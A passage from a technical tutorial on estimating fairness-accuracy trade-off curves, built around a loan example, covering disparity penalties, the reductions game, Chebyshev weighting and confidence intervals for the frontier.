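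Passing this test doesn't prove that the limit is right. Apart from noise, the error of any trained model is an upper bound on the data limit, but ordinary data provide no equally firm lower bound. If no two applicants have the same features, there is only one outcome for each set of features, and we can't tell from the records alone whether an outcome was really uncertain or followed a pattern that nobody has found yet. Repeated labels for the same case, as in CIFAR-10H, give direct evidence of uncertainty, but each loan has only one outcome.

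## Estimating the curve by training models under a fairness constraint

A developer can train new models that give up some accuracy for parity, one for each point on the curve, instead of adjusting the cut-offs of an existing model. This takes more computing time and often gains little if group membership is available and the scores are good, as in the comparison by Chai and colleagues.

Training under a fairness constraint is more useful than setting separate cut-offs when the lender can't use group membership at prediction time. Separate cut-offs require knowing each new applicant's group, whereas a training method needs group membership only for past cases. Training can also help when a model's scores are poor, since adjusting cut-offs can't fix a bad ranking of applicants.

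Sometimes the model must also be of a fixed kind, such as a short scorecard that loan officers can check by hand. Adjusting the most accurate scorecard to achieve parity doesn't necessarily produce the most accurate scorecard with parity. Suppose a lender may use only one feature. A model using income has an error of 20% and a disparity of 0.30, while one using payment history has an error of 21% and no disparity. Ordinary training selects income, but removing the disparity from that model may raise the error by far more than the one percentage point added by switching to payment history.

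A model trained this way may still work by inferring the group, as Lipton and colleagues suspected. In an example in *Fairness vs Performance*, a training method produced group-specific cut-offs without access to the protected attribute.

### Adding a penalty for disparity

The most common method is to minimize

loss + λ · |D̃|,

where the loss is a smooth measure of error and D̃ is a smooth stand-in for the difference of selection rates. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. The developer repeats the training for a grid of λ values, and each run gives one point. (Some newer methods train one network for all values of λ.)

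A smooth stand-in for the difference in selection rates is necessary because most training methods improve a model in small steps. Let z be the model's raw output for an applicant, with approval if z > 0. A tiny change in the model usually moves no applicant's z across zero, so the selection rates stay the same and don't show which way to adjust the model. The developer therefore replaces the yes-or-no decision with a smooth function φ(z) and defines the stand-in, D̃, as the average of φ(z) in group 1 minus the average in group 0.

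A stand-in can be zero when the real disparity is large. Suppose the four applicants in group 1 have outputs of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and the four in group 0 have outputs of −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups have an average output of zero, so a stand-in that compares the averages is zero. But the model approves applicants with positive outputs, which means three in group 1 and one in group 0, so the disparity is 0.5. The table shows several stand-ins from the literature, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function.

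| Stand-in | φ(z) | Value of D̃ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | z | 0 |
| Convex-concave | min(0, z) | 0 |
| Log-sigmoid | log(1 + e^z) | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, z + 1) | 0.50 |
| Sigmoid | σ(z) | 0.12 |
| Steeper sigmoid | σ(5z) | 0.49 |

The hinge is correct here only by luck. If the output of 3 in group 0 were 5 instead, the hinge would also give zero, although no decision would change.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, point out that the linear stand-in ignores the model's intercept. Adding 2 to every output in the example leaves the stand-in at zero, but the model now approves all of group 0 and three quarters of group 1, so the gap has reversed. When they trained a flexible classifier on a sample of Adult, tightening the limit on the linear stand-in had no effect on the real disparity unless they also restricted the classifier's complexity. A flexible model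 can satisfy the limit by giving a few people extreme outputs, which changes the average but hardly any decisions.

Another approach limits the disparity with an upper and a lower bound, and comes with a guarantee about the real disparity. On the example data, no model could satisfy both bounds when the permitted disparity was 1.13 or less. The real disparity can never exceed 1, so the guarantee ruled nothing out.

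Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, trace the problem to people far from the decision boundary. The error of a stand-in φ is the difference between the groups' averages of 1{z > 0} − φ(z). If φ is unbounded, a single person can make this error arbitrarily large. In their logistic regressions, 7.6% of people in Adult and 5.1% in COMPAS were far from the boundary, and the models gave almost all of them a positive prediction.

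They recommend the sigmoid σ(wz) with an adjustable steepness w. If σ(w|z|) is at least 0.99 for everyone, each group's average is within 0.01 of its selection rate, so the stand-in is within 0.02 of the real disparity. But a very steep sigmoid is almost flat away from zero, which makes training difficult again. On Adult, COMPAS and a bank marketing dataset, their version gave lower disparity than the unbounded stand-ins, and its results varied less between runs.

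Lohaus and colleagues instead keep a convex stand-in but drop the absolute value, so the model moves from favouring one group to favouring the other as λ grows. They prove that under certain conditions, including strong convexity, the real disparity changes continuously with λ, so it must be zero at some λ. A search that measures the real disparity can find that value.

For numerical predictions, *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) first solves a convex problem that uses a stand-in for the exact disparity. This takes about five seconds for 2,000 observations, but the stand-in tends to underestimate the disparity. A second stage starts from this solution and adjusts the coefficients one at a time, using the exact disparity.

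A developer can also set a limit on disparity instead of a penalty. A limit of 0.05 is easier to interpret than λ = 0.3, but it makes training harder. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) found no standard method for training neural networks under constraints, and no algorithm with convergence guarantees for the general case. In their benchmark on US census data, they limit the difference in average loss between groups, because loss is continuous, and they report statistical parity without constraining it. Equal losses don't imply parity, since in the loan example a single cut-off of 0.5 gives both groups the same error but very different selection rates.

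### The reductions method

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns the problem into a series of ordinary training runs on weighted examples. The method is a game in which a learner chooses a classifier and a second player sets penalties for exceeding the disparity limits.

With two groups, there are four limits. Each group's selection rate may be at most ε above the overall rate and at most ε below it. Let v_k be the amount by which a classifier exceeds limit k, which is negative if it satisfies the limit with room to spare. The learner wants to minimize

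error + Σ_k λ_k · v_k,

and the other player chooses the prices λ_k to maximize it. Prices can't be negative, and they add up to at most a fixed number B. Each round has the following steps:

1. Set the prices to λ_k = B · exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ_j exp(θ_j)). All the θ_k start at zero.
2. Give each past applicant two costs. Refusal costs 1 if the person repaid and 0 otherwise. Approval costs 1 if the person defaulted and 0 otherwise, plus a group adjustment c_a = λ_a/p_a − Σ_b λ_b. Here λ_a is the price on group a's upper limit minus the price on its lower limit.
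3. Train a classifier to minimize the total cost. Any learner that accepts weights can do this, with the cheaper decision as the label and the difference between the two costs as the weight.
4. Add the classifier to a mixture in which every round so far has equal weight.
5. Measure v_k with the new classifier's actual decisions, and replace θ_k with θ_k + s · v_k, where s is a step size.
6. Stop when neither player could gain more than a small tolerance τ by departing from their average choice.

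The result is a randomized classifier. For each applicant, the lender draws one of the trained classifiers at random and follows its decision.

In the loan example, suppose the learner can use group membership and finds the best classifier in every round. With ε = 0, B = 1 and s = 1, the game proceeds as follows:

| Round | Cut-offs (group 1, group 0) | Gap of the new classifier | Gap of the mixture |
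|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 25.0 points | 25.0 points |
| 2 | 0.55, 0.45 | 12.5 points | 18.8 points |
| 3 | 0.57, 0.43 | 6.4 points | 14.6 points |
| 5 | 0.59, 0.41 | 1.7 points | 9.8 points |
| 50 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.0 points | 1.0 point |

The Lagrange multipliers converge to an adjustment of 0.2 in group 1 and −0.2 in group 0. People who repaid then have a weight of 0.8 in group 1 and 1.2 in group 0, and these weights are swapped for people who defaulted. The learner therefore approves applicants in group 1 if 0.8η > 1.2(1 − η), which means η > 0.6. The game gives the same cut-offs as the formula without using it. A group-blind learner would use the same kind of weights but could not use group as a feature.

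The mixture lags because it still contains the early classifiers. Convergence can also be slow in the worst case. For two groups, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the game ends within 16B² · ln(5)/τ² rounds, and that the mixture exceeds a limit by at most (1 + 2τ)/B, apart from sampling error. With B = 10 and τ = 0.05, this allows an excess of 0.11 and up to about a million rounds. They also assume that the learner finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error. In practice, learners such as logistic regression minimize a smooth loss instead.

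The limit ε applies to the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate, so it isn't the same as δ. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, the gap between two groups can be up to twice ε. When there are only two groups, the largest possible gap is exactly ε divided by the larger group's share. An ε of 0.05 therefore allows a gap of 0.10 between groups of equal size, but only 0.056 if the shares are 90% and 10%. Curves from different software are comparable only if ε is first converted to a gap between groups, or if both curves use measured gaps.

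With two groups, the developer can also use a simpler version without the game. The adjustments always satisfy p₁c₁ + p₀c₀ = 0, so one number determines both. Setting c₁ = t/p₁ makes that number the threshold shift t. The developer then trains one weighted, non-random classifier for each value of t on a grid. *FIFA* (2022) recommends this version for large models because the randomized classifier requires storing every model from the game. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

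They tested the game on Adult, COMPAS, a law school dataset and the Dutch census, using logistic regression and boosted decision trees. They set ε to values between 0.001 and 0.1 and included group membership as a feature, so that post-processing had no advantage. On the test data, the game matched or beat the other methods, within statistical uncertainty. Post-processing removed the disparity but sometimes had higher error. Reweighting the training data once, without a game, gave points on the frontier but often left substantial disparity. The grid version sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but it performed almost the same as the game on the test data.

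In *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026) extend the game to more than two classes and to several fairness constraints at once. Their version of parity requires every class to have the same share in every group, so nobody has to choose a favourable class. They compared the method with six others on ten datasets and report fairness improvements of up to 92%, but a percentage reduction in disparity doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses under a given limit on disparity.

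Changing labels can have the same effect as changing weights. Zeng, Ward and Cheng (2024), in *FairRR*, randomly change some positive labels to negative in the favoured group and some negative labels to positive in the other, then train an ordinary model. In the loan example, changing a sixth of these labels moves the best cut-offs to 0.6 and 0.4. They choose the share of labels to change by bisection, retraining the model at each step. On Adult, they set five disparity limits from 0 to 0.16 and averaged results over 100 splits of the data. The measured disparity was within 0.007 of every limit, and accuracy rose from 82.0% at the strictest limit to 84.1% at the loosest.

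### Reaching a dent in the curve

The curve for a fixed model class may have a dent, and a penalty method can't find the models inside it. Suppose a lender can choose among three models:

| Model | Error | Disparity | Sum at λ = 0.1 | Sum at λ = 0.2 | Sum at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.180 | 0.200 | 0.240 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.202 | 0.214 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

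None of them dominates another. But the sum of error and λ times disparity is lowest for A when λ is below 0.2 and for C when it is above. B beats A only when λ is above 0.375 and beats C only when λ is below 0.083, so no λ selects B, even on a finer grid.

Wei and Niethammer use the Chebyshev method, which minimizes the larger of two weighted quantities instead of their sum. They first rescale error and disparity so that each runs from about 0 to 1. In the example, A, B and C then have errors of 0, 0.75 and 1 and disparities of 1, 0.6 and 0. For a weight μ between 0 and 1, the method minimizes

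max{(1 − μ) · rescaled error, μ · rescaled disparity}.

At μ = 0.5, the result is 0.5 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.5 for C, so the method selects B, as it does for every μ between 0.43 and 0.625. In theory, each point on the frontier is the solution for some weight. However, a solution may not be on the frontier, since it can tie with another model on one axis and be worse on the other.

A lender who is willing to choose between models at random doesn't need B. Using A for a random 60% of applicants and C for the rest gives a disparity of 0.12 and an error of 0.176, compared with an error of 0.19 for B. The reductions method forms such mixtures itself. The Chebyshev method is therefore most useful when the lender has to use a single model that always gives the same applicant the same answer.

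Wei and Niethammer trained neural networks on Adult, once for race and once for gender, and on recidivism data for race. With 15 weights and 100 random splits, they trained 1,500 networks for each version of the method, and each network took about half an hour. For comparison, they trained an adversarial method, in which a second network is trained to identify the group from the first network's predictions. They then counted the points that no other point from the same method dominated.

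| Method | Adult, gender | Adult, race | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, disparity measured in one layer | 44 | 33 | 89 |
| Chebyshev, disparity measured in all layers | 27 | 27 | 53 |
| Adversarial | 13 | 9 | 27 |

This is weak evidence that the Chebyshev method beats a weighted sum under statistical parity. The adversarial method uses a different objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing a sum with a maximum. Its classifier was also trained much less, on 200 small batches after brief pretraining, compared with 500 passes through the data. The counts are based on a causal measure of disparity, which compares people whose features are typical of either group, rather than on statistical parity. A method with more points also isn't necessarily better, because one model can dominate dozens of others.

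Wei and Niethammer acknowledge that the Chebyshev method still often produced dominated points, probably because training a network never finds the exact optimum. They also found that many different weights led to nearly identical networks.

### Training for both objectives at once

In *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, Liu and Vicente build the whole curve in a single run without choosing weights in advance. At each step, they use small random batches of data to compute one gradient for the loss and one for a stand-in for disparity. They then find the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. A small step against this average lowers both objectives, apart from the noise in the batches. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the shortest average is zero, and no small step can improve both objectives.

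One such path leads to only one model, so Liu and Vicente keep a list of models, starting with five random ones. In each round, they take several noisy steps from each model on the list, add the resulting models and remove every dominated model. They stop when the list holds 1,500 models or a path reaches 1,000 steps. When new data arrive, the search can continue from the existing list.

They applied this to group-blind logistic regression with the square of the linear stand-in. On 20 simulated datasets, they compared it with solving a separate problem for each of a series of limits. The separate solutions were slightly more accurate, but the list was better spread along the curve and took less computing time. Of the separate solutions, 70–80% were dominated. Because the problem is convex, exact solutions should not be dominated, so the solver had probably stopped short of the optimum in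 many cases.

On the Adult dataset, with gender as the group, the list reached zero disparity with a loss of about 2 percentage points of accuracy. The stand-in for disparity rose with the real disparity, as one would hope for a simple linear model.

Evolutionary algorithms also keep a population of models and can explore dents in the curve. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), they scale poorly to large neural networks, and gradient-based training on a weighted combination of the objectives is still the dominant approach in deep learning.

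### From trained models to a curve

All these methods produce a cloud of points, and the way a developer turns it into a curve can matter as much as the choice of method. The following procedure works for any of them:

1. Divide the data into three parts, for training, choosing and reporting.
2. Choose a grid of settings. Wei and Niethammer found that evenly spaced weights produce clumps of similar models, and they used roughly logarithmic spacing.
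3. Train with several random seeds at each setting, and include an ordinary model without any fairness term.
4. On the second part of the data, measure each model's error and real difference of selection rates. The stand-in and the limit used in training don't belong on the plot.
5. Remove the dominated models. To do this, sort the models by disparity, with the lower error first if there is a tie, and go through them from the lowest disparity upwards. Keep a model only if its error is lower than that of every model kept so far.
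6. If lotteries are acceptable, also remove models that lie above a straight line between two others.
7. Measure the remaining models on the third part and plot all of them, even if some now dominate others.

Using separate data for reporting prevents a selection effect. Suppose 20 models have the same disparity and a true error of 20%, and the developer tests each on a different sample of 1,000 people. The lowest of the 20 measured errors will be about 17.6% on average. If the developer plots only that result, the curve will be more than two percentage points too low. Wei and Niethammer's plots are open to this problem because the researchers pool models from 100 splits, measure each on its own test data and then discard the dominated ones. Agarwal and colleagues avoid it by selecting their mixtures on the training data and plotting their performance on the test data.

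The report should also state how many models were trained. A method that trains 1,500 models has more chances of a lucky result than one that trains 15, so a fair comparison gives each method the same number of runs and similar tuning effort.

Several patterns suggest that a curve reflects faulty training and not the trade-off itself:

- **Gaps.** If neighbouring values of λ lead to very different models with nothing in between, the grid may be too coarse or the curve may have a dent. A finer grid fixes only the first. For a dent, the developer can try the Chebyshev method, a direct limit on disparity or a mixture.
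- **Reversals.** The lowest error can't fall when the limit becomes stricter. If the measured error does, the cause is noise or incomplete training. More seeds help with both, and so does starting each run from the solution at the neighbouring setting.
- **A poor unconstrained end.** At λ = 0, the method should match an ordinary model of the same kind. Suppose the ordinary model has an error of 15%, while the fairness method has 18% at λ = 0 and 19% at parity. Parity then appears to cost one point, but the lender would lose four by switching from the ordinary model.
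- **Disparity that stops falling.** If the stand-in keeps shrinking as λ grows and the real disparity doesn't, the stand-in no longer measures what it should. A bounded stand-in, a simpler model or the reductions method may help.
- **A parity end worse than a constant rule.** Approving everybody or nobody always satisfies parity. A trained model with a higher error than the better of these two rules is useless, and the developer should look for a fault in the training before drawing any conclusion about the cost of parity.

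## Measuring how uncertain an estimated curve is

A developer estimates a trade-off curve from data on a limited number of people, and the resulting uncertainty can be as large as the increase in error that parity causes. In the loan example, exact parity raises the error rate by 1.25 percentage points, from 28.75% to 30%. Suppose the lender tests the most accurate model and the parity model on 4,500 people with known outcomes, half from each group.

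### Sampling error in the loan example

If a model's true error is R and the test sample has n people, the measured error has a standard error of √(R(1 − R)/n). A 95% confidence interval, which contains the true value in 95% of samples, extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For the most accurate model, that is

1.96 × √(0.2875 × 0.7125 / 4,500) = 0.013,

or ±1.3 points. This calculation uses the normal approximation, which works well for a sample of this size. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that is valid for any sample size, but it is wider:

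√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 4,500)) = 0.020.

The disparity is harder to measure than the error, because each selection rate comes from only half of the sample and both rates are uncertain:

1.96 × √(0.625 × 0.375 / 2,250 + 0.375 × 0.625 / 2,250) = 0.028.

If only 225 of the 4,500 people belonged to group 0, the interval would grow from ±2.8 to ±6.5 points.

The lender can measure the cost of parity more precisely by testing both models on the same people. The models agree on 87.5% of applicants, who therefore add nothing to the difference in error. For the remaining 12.5%, exactly one model is right. Count +1 when only the parity model is wrong, −1 when only the other model is wrong, and 0 when they agree. The average of these numbers is 0.0125, their variance is 0.125 − 0.0125², and the interval for the average is

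1.96 × √(0.1248 / 4,500) = 0.010.

The lender then knows the accuracy loss to about ±1.0 points, compared with ±1.9 if each model had its own sample of 4,500. An estimate of 1.25 points would still have an interval from 0.2 to 2.3. Narrowing the interval to ±0.25 points would take about 77,000 people.

Taking the absolute value of the disparity biases the estimate upward near parity. A model with exact parity will almost always show some gap in a sample, and the absolute value makes every gap positive. With 2,250 people in each group and selection rates of 50%, the measured disparity averages 1.2 percentage points although the true value is zero.

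All these intervals treat the trained models as fixed, so they don't cover the variation from training on another sample or with another random seed. Many published plots show the spread over repeated random splits of one dataset, which includes some of that variation. But the splits reuse the same people, so averaging over 100 of them doesn't provide 100 times as much evidence, and the standard error of that average is usually too small.

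### Why the best points look too good

A curve through the best test results looks too good, because some of those models did well by luck. Suppose the lender trains 20 parity models, all with a true error of 30%, and tests them on the same 4,500 people. If any two of them disagree on 12.5% of applicants, the lowest of the 20 measured errors will be about 0.7 points too low on average. With only one model at the other end of the curve, parity would seem to raise the error by about 0.55 points instead of 1.25. Testing all models on the same people reduces the effect, because their measured errors then tend to rise and fall together. With independent samples of the same size, the lowest error would be about 1.3 points too low, which would hide the whole increase.

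An ordinary confidence interval around the selected point doesn't correct this, because it is centred on the lucky value. Without fresh data, the lender needs an interval that accounts for having chosen the point from 20 candidates.

### One network for the whole curve

Taufiq and colleagues estimate the model-class frontier and put confidence intervals around it. They train only one network, with a technique called You Only Train Once (YOTO). The network takes λ, the weight on the disparity penalty, as an additional input. For each batch of training data, they draw a new λ between 0.000001 and 10 and minimize the usual loss plus λ times a sigmoid approximation of disparity. Small auxiliary networks turn λ into a scale and a shift for the main network's internal values. After training, the developer can enter different values of λ to get different points on the curve.

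They then measure accuracy and disparity on calibration data held out from training. Their axes are swapped, so the curve gives the smallest disparity at each level of accuracy.

The upper bound on this curve comes from one-sided limits for a single λ. Suppose the lender's parity model has a measured accuracy of 70% and a measured disparity of zero on the 4,500 people. With 97.5% confidence each, its true accuracy is at least 68.7% and its true disparity is at most 2.9 points. The lender can therefore be at least 95% confident that an accuracy of 68.7% is compatible with a disparity of 2.9 points or less, because this model achieves both. A badly trained network also gives a valid upper bound, but a looser one.

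A lower bound is harder to get, since a model's own disparity doesn't rule out a better model. Taufiq and colleagues therefore subtract an unknown gap:

smallest possible disparity ≥ lower limit on the model's disparity − Δ.

Here Δ is the difference between the model's true disparity and the smallest disparity possible at its accuracy. The bound applies at the upper limit on the model's accuracy. To estimate Δ, they separately train two more models with randomly chosen values of λ. If either model beats the network's curve on the calibration data, they set Δ to the largest improvement and lower the whole bound by that amount. Otherwise they set Δ to zero.

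This is only a plausibility check. The two additional models use the same kind of penalty as the network, so the check would miss a weakness that all three share. Taufiq and colleagues prove that Δ shrinks as the training sample grows, but only for a model that exactly minimizes the measured disparity at a given measured accuracy. Training on a smooth approximation doesn't guarantee that the model will reach that minimum.

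The confidence level also applies to one λ at a time. The proof assumes a fixed λ, so it doesn't cover using the calibration data to choose a λ that suits a desired accuracy.

### Results on four datasets

Taufiq and colleagues tested the method on Adult, COMPAS, CelebA (predicting whether a person in a photograph is smiling) and Jigsaw (predicting whether an online comment is toxic). They kept 10% of each dataset for calibration, which is about 20,000 photographs for CelebA and about 620 defendants for COMPAS. With these sample sizes, a 95% Hoeffding interval for accuracy alone is ±1.0 percentage points for CelebA and ±5.5 for COMPAS. They also computed intervals using the normal approximation, Bernstein's inequality (which takes the variance into account) and the bootstrap (which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data).

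Researchers can use the intervals to judge other fairness methods. A point counts as suboptimal if its disparity lies above the upper bound for its accuracy. The table shows the share of suboptimal points under statistical parity, using Bernstein intervals.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | CelebA | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 100% | 0% | 82% | 91% |
| Post-processing with randomized cut-offs | 67% | 33% | 44% | 50% |
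| Log-sigmoid penalty | 73% | 75% | 0% | 60% |
| Reductions | 87% | 17% | not reported | not reported |
| Linear penalty | 40% | 18% | 12% | 24% |
| Kernel density estimate of disparity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Sigmoid penalty, separate models | 2% | 0% | 0% | 12% |

Across all datasets and three fairness measures (statistical parity, equalized odds and equal true positive rates), the reported share of suboptimal points is 45% for adversarial training, 35% for post-processing, 33% for the log-sigmoid penalty, 21% for reductions, 14% for the linear penalty, 3% for the kernel density method and 2% for the separate models. The figure for reductions is hard to reconcile with the detailed results, which cover only Adult and COMPAS and average above 50%. Even if the other two datasets had no suboptimal points, the average over all four would be 27%.

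The shares also depend on the settings chosen for each method. For reductions, the disparity limits were evenly spaced between 0 and 1. Most of these limits are looser than the disparity of an ordinary model on Adult, so the method probably returned nearly the same model many times. The 87% may therefore include the same poor point many times, and it is weak evidence of how the method performs at strict limits.

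A tested method's measured accuracy and disparity are uncertain too. In a stricter comparison, Taufiq and colleagues used each suboptimal point's upper limit for accuracy and lower limit for disparity. The overall share of points judged suboptimal fell from 45% to 20% for adversarial training and from 35% to 23% for post-processing, but only from 33% to 25% for the log-sigmoid penalty. Sampling noise could therefore explain more than half of the apparent failures of adversarial training.

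Few points lay below the lower bounds, which supports the choice of Δ. On Adult, 25% of the separately trained models fell below the bound for statistical parity before the adjustment, and none did afterwards. The network's design may explain why the adjustment was needed. For Adult and COMPAS, the network is a logistic regression, and λ only rescales and shifts the final output. If the scale is positive, this can't change the order of applicants, so λ only moves the cut-off that all applicants share. In the loan example, moving a common cut-off between 0.2 and 0.8 doesn't change the disparity.

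Taufiq and colleagues also ran a simulation with a known curve, using 5,000 training cases and 2,000 calibration cases. All four kinds of interval contained the true curve. But the simulation had only one feature, and its true curve consisted of cut-offs on that feature, which this network can represent.

Training the single network took about 105 minutes on average, while most competing methods required training 40 separate models at roughly 100 minutes each, hence the roughly 40-fold saving in time. The saving drops to about 13-fold if the two additional models are included. Post-processing took 95 minutes for a base model and 10 minutes for each of 40 settings, so the single network was only about five times as fast as post-processing.

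### A band for the whole curve

If the lender plots 15 points with a separate 95% interval for each, the chance that at least one interval misses its true value is greater than 5%. A simple correction raises the confidence level for each point to 99.67%, which widens the interval for the error from ±1.3 to ±2.0 percentage points. The correction covers only those 15 points and doesn't account for neighbouring points having similar errors.

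Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, use the shape of the set of achievable results to treat all points together. In the loan example, the tangent at exact parity sets a limit for every model:

error + 0.1 · D ≥ 0.30.

Each value of t gives such a line, and together these lines determine the convex set of achievable points. The set's support function gives the line's position for every direction.

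This function is easy to estimate because it is an average over people. For each person, the lender picks the decision with the lower expected loss, including the penalty for disparity, and then averages these losses. If the lender knew the scores, it could locate the line at t = 0.1 to within about 1.3 points using the test sample of 4,500. Liu and Molinari prove that with enough data, the estimation errors in all directions jointly follow a Gaussian process, a normal distribution for whole functions. The lender can therefore calculate a margin of error that holds for all directions at once.

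In practice, the lender has to estimate the scores first, and errors in them affect the result. The February 2024 draft handles this with polynomial regression under strong smoothness conditions. For example, with ten features, the expected losses must have at least 15 derivatives. In a June 2025 revision, Liu and Molinari instead use debiased machine learning, which adjusts the estimate so that small errors in the scores have little effect on it.

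Their fairness measure is the gap between the groups' expected losses, such as error rates, so their results don't apply directly to statistical parity. In the loan example, a common cut-off of 0.5 makes their measure zero, although the selection rates differ by 25 percentage points. They use the support function to test whether a given algorithm is on the frontier and to estimate that algorithm's distance from the fairest point. The tests are also relevant to the legal search for less discriminatory alternatives.

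*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends the method to statistical parity. It describes each algorithm by three numbers: the error in each of the two groups and the difference between the groups' selection rates. The set of achievable triples is convex and has a support function of the same kind. The curve T(δ) corresponds to directions that weight the two errors by the groups' shares. The algorithms in the paper do not use group membership, so the method estimates the group-blind frontier, which in the loan example is much steeper than the group-aware one. The draft, dated 14 October 2026, is preliminary, and the software and applications are still in development.

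Liu and colleagues also offer two solutions for missing outcomes. A lender sees repayment only for approved applicants, so an error rate calculated from them may be wrong for everybody else. One solution assumes that approval was random among people with the same recorded features. The lender can then weight each observed borrower by the inverse of the chance of approval, so a borrower with a one in four chance counts four times. This fails if loan officers used information that is not in the records.

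The second solution makes no assumption about how the officers decided. To check whether an existing rule can be improved, the lender assumes that the rule was right in every case where the outcome is missing. If another rule still has fewer errors in both groups and no more disparity, it is better whatever the missing outcomes are. Both solutions need variation in past approvals, because a lender who always refused a certain kind of applicant has no outcomes to learn from about such applicants.

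### How estimation affects each group

Large-sample theory doesn't bound how far a fitted model may be from its target with, say, 500 people. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025, revised October 2026) derives bounds for limited samples in a linear regression with two groups. One model serves both groups, and fairness means a small difference between the groups' average squared errors. The developer gives each group's error a weight and minimizes the weighted average.

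They find that estimating a model from a finite sample can make its predictions worse for one group and better for the other. Suppose a salary model has no features, so it must predict the same number for everybody, and the groups' average salaries are 50 and 60 thousand. With equal weights, the best prediction is 55, and each group has an excess squared error of 25. If the estimate from a finite sample is 56, the excess falls to 16 in the higher-paid group and rises to 36 in the other. The weighted average rises only from 25 to 26, so it doesn't show how much the error changed in each group.

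Fallah and colleagues also study how to divide a fixed number of observations between the groups. If the developer already knows how the features are distributed, for instance from a large file of applicants without outcomes, collecting more data from the group with the larger weight, noisier outcomes or more relevant variation in its features is best. If the distribution is unknown and the relationship between features and outcomes differs strongly between the groups, similar sample sizes are better, even when the weights are unequal.

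Their final result covers the whole frontier. With high probability, the fitted models' errors are close to their targets' errors for all weights at once, and the gap shrinks with the square roots of the two group sizes. If the smaller group dominates the bound, the developer needs four times as many people from that group to halve it.

These bounds do not apply to statistical parity, because two groups can have equal squared errors but very different predictions. The closest results for parity are the learning rates of Zeng and colleagues for decisions and of Fukuchi for numerical predictions. They describe how fast the error falls, but their constants are unknown, so a developer can't turn them into an error bar.

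### Small and intersecting groups

Combining attributes such as sex, age and ethnicity quickly produces groups with only a few people. The largest gap between any two groups then becomes a misleading measure of disparity. Suppose a model selects exactly half of each of ten groups in the population, and the test sample has 50 people from each. The largest measured gap will average about 22 points, even though the true gap is zero.

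*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a group's selection rate differs from everyone else's, instead of setting a fixed limit on the gap. The test counts the people selected and rejected inside and outside the group. If each of these four sets has at least 30 people, it uses the normal approximation. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating all combinations of the four sets' shares as equally likely, updates this with the counts and draws many plausible values of the gap. It finds a violation if the middle 95% of these values excludes zero.

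The choice of method can matter when a group is small. For example, if two of ten people in a group get a loan and the approval rate among several thousand others is 50%, the measured gap is −30 percentage points. The normal approximation gives an interval from −55 to −5 points, which excludes zero and so suggests a violation of parity, but its lower end would require a negative approval rate. The Bayesian interval runs from −44 to +2 points, which includes zero.

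Ferrara and colleagues calculate how large a group must be for the test to detect a disparity. If the model rejects 30% of the population, the test can detect a disparity in a group of ten only if at least six people are rejected. If the model rejects 90%, the group must have at least 35 people, even if all of them are rejected. Ferrara (2026) calls the range of smaller sizes a "no-power zone" in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*.

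A test cannot replace a disparity limit. In a small group, failing to find a violation is weak evidence of parity. With a million people in each of two groups, a gap of 0.14 points is statistically significant, though it may not matter. A developer who tests 40 groups at the 5% level should expect about two false alarms even if every group has parity. The interval is therefore more informative than the test result, and it can be compared with δ.

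### Missing group labels

Some lenders know the group of only a few applicants. If 25 people in each group have labels, the interval for the disparity in the loan example is about ±27 points. The lender could train a model to predict the group of everyone else, but its mistakes bias the result. If the model assigns 10% of each group to the wrong group, and these mistakes are unrelated to the loan decisions, a true disparity of 25 points appears as 20.

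Taufiq and colleagues combine the two sources. They use the large unlabelled sample to find a confidence interval for the disparity with predicted groups. On the small labelled sample, they calculate the difference between the disparities with true and with predicted groups, and bootstrap an interval for that difference. Adding the two intervals gives an interval for the true disparity. If each has 95% confidence, the sum has at least 90%, apart from the bootstrap's approximation error.

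They tested this with 50 labelled people and 2,000 to 2,500 unlabelled ones from Adult, COMPAS and CelebA. When the group predictions were less than 90% accurate, intervals computed as if those predictions were correct missed parts of the curves measured with true labels. The combined intervals were wider but contained those curves.

### What a report of a curve must state

A reader can judge a curve only if the report states:

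- whether it estimates the data limit, the model-class frontier or the performance of particular trained models, and whether those models use group membership
- the disparity measure and the groups compared
- the number of test cases in each group and how many of them the model selected
- how many models the developer trained, and which data determined the choice of plotted points
- how the developer calculated the intervals, their confidence level, whether they hold for one point or the whole curve, and whether they include variation in training
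- for any claim about the cost of parity, an interval for the difference between models on the same people
- how many outcomes and group labels were missing, and how the developer dealt with them

For the loan example, the main result could read, "We tested two group-aware models on 4,500 applicants, 2,250 from each group, whose data we had not used to train or choose models. The parity model's error rate was 1.25 percentage points higher than that of the most accurate model (95% interval 0.2 to 2.3), and its difference in selection rates was 25 points smaller (23.1 to 26.9). The intervals don't include variation from retraining."

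## What measured curves show on real data

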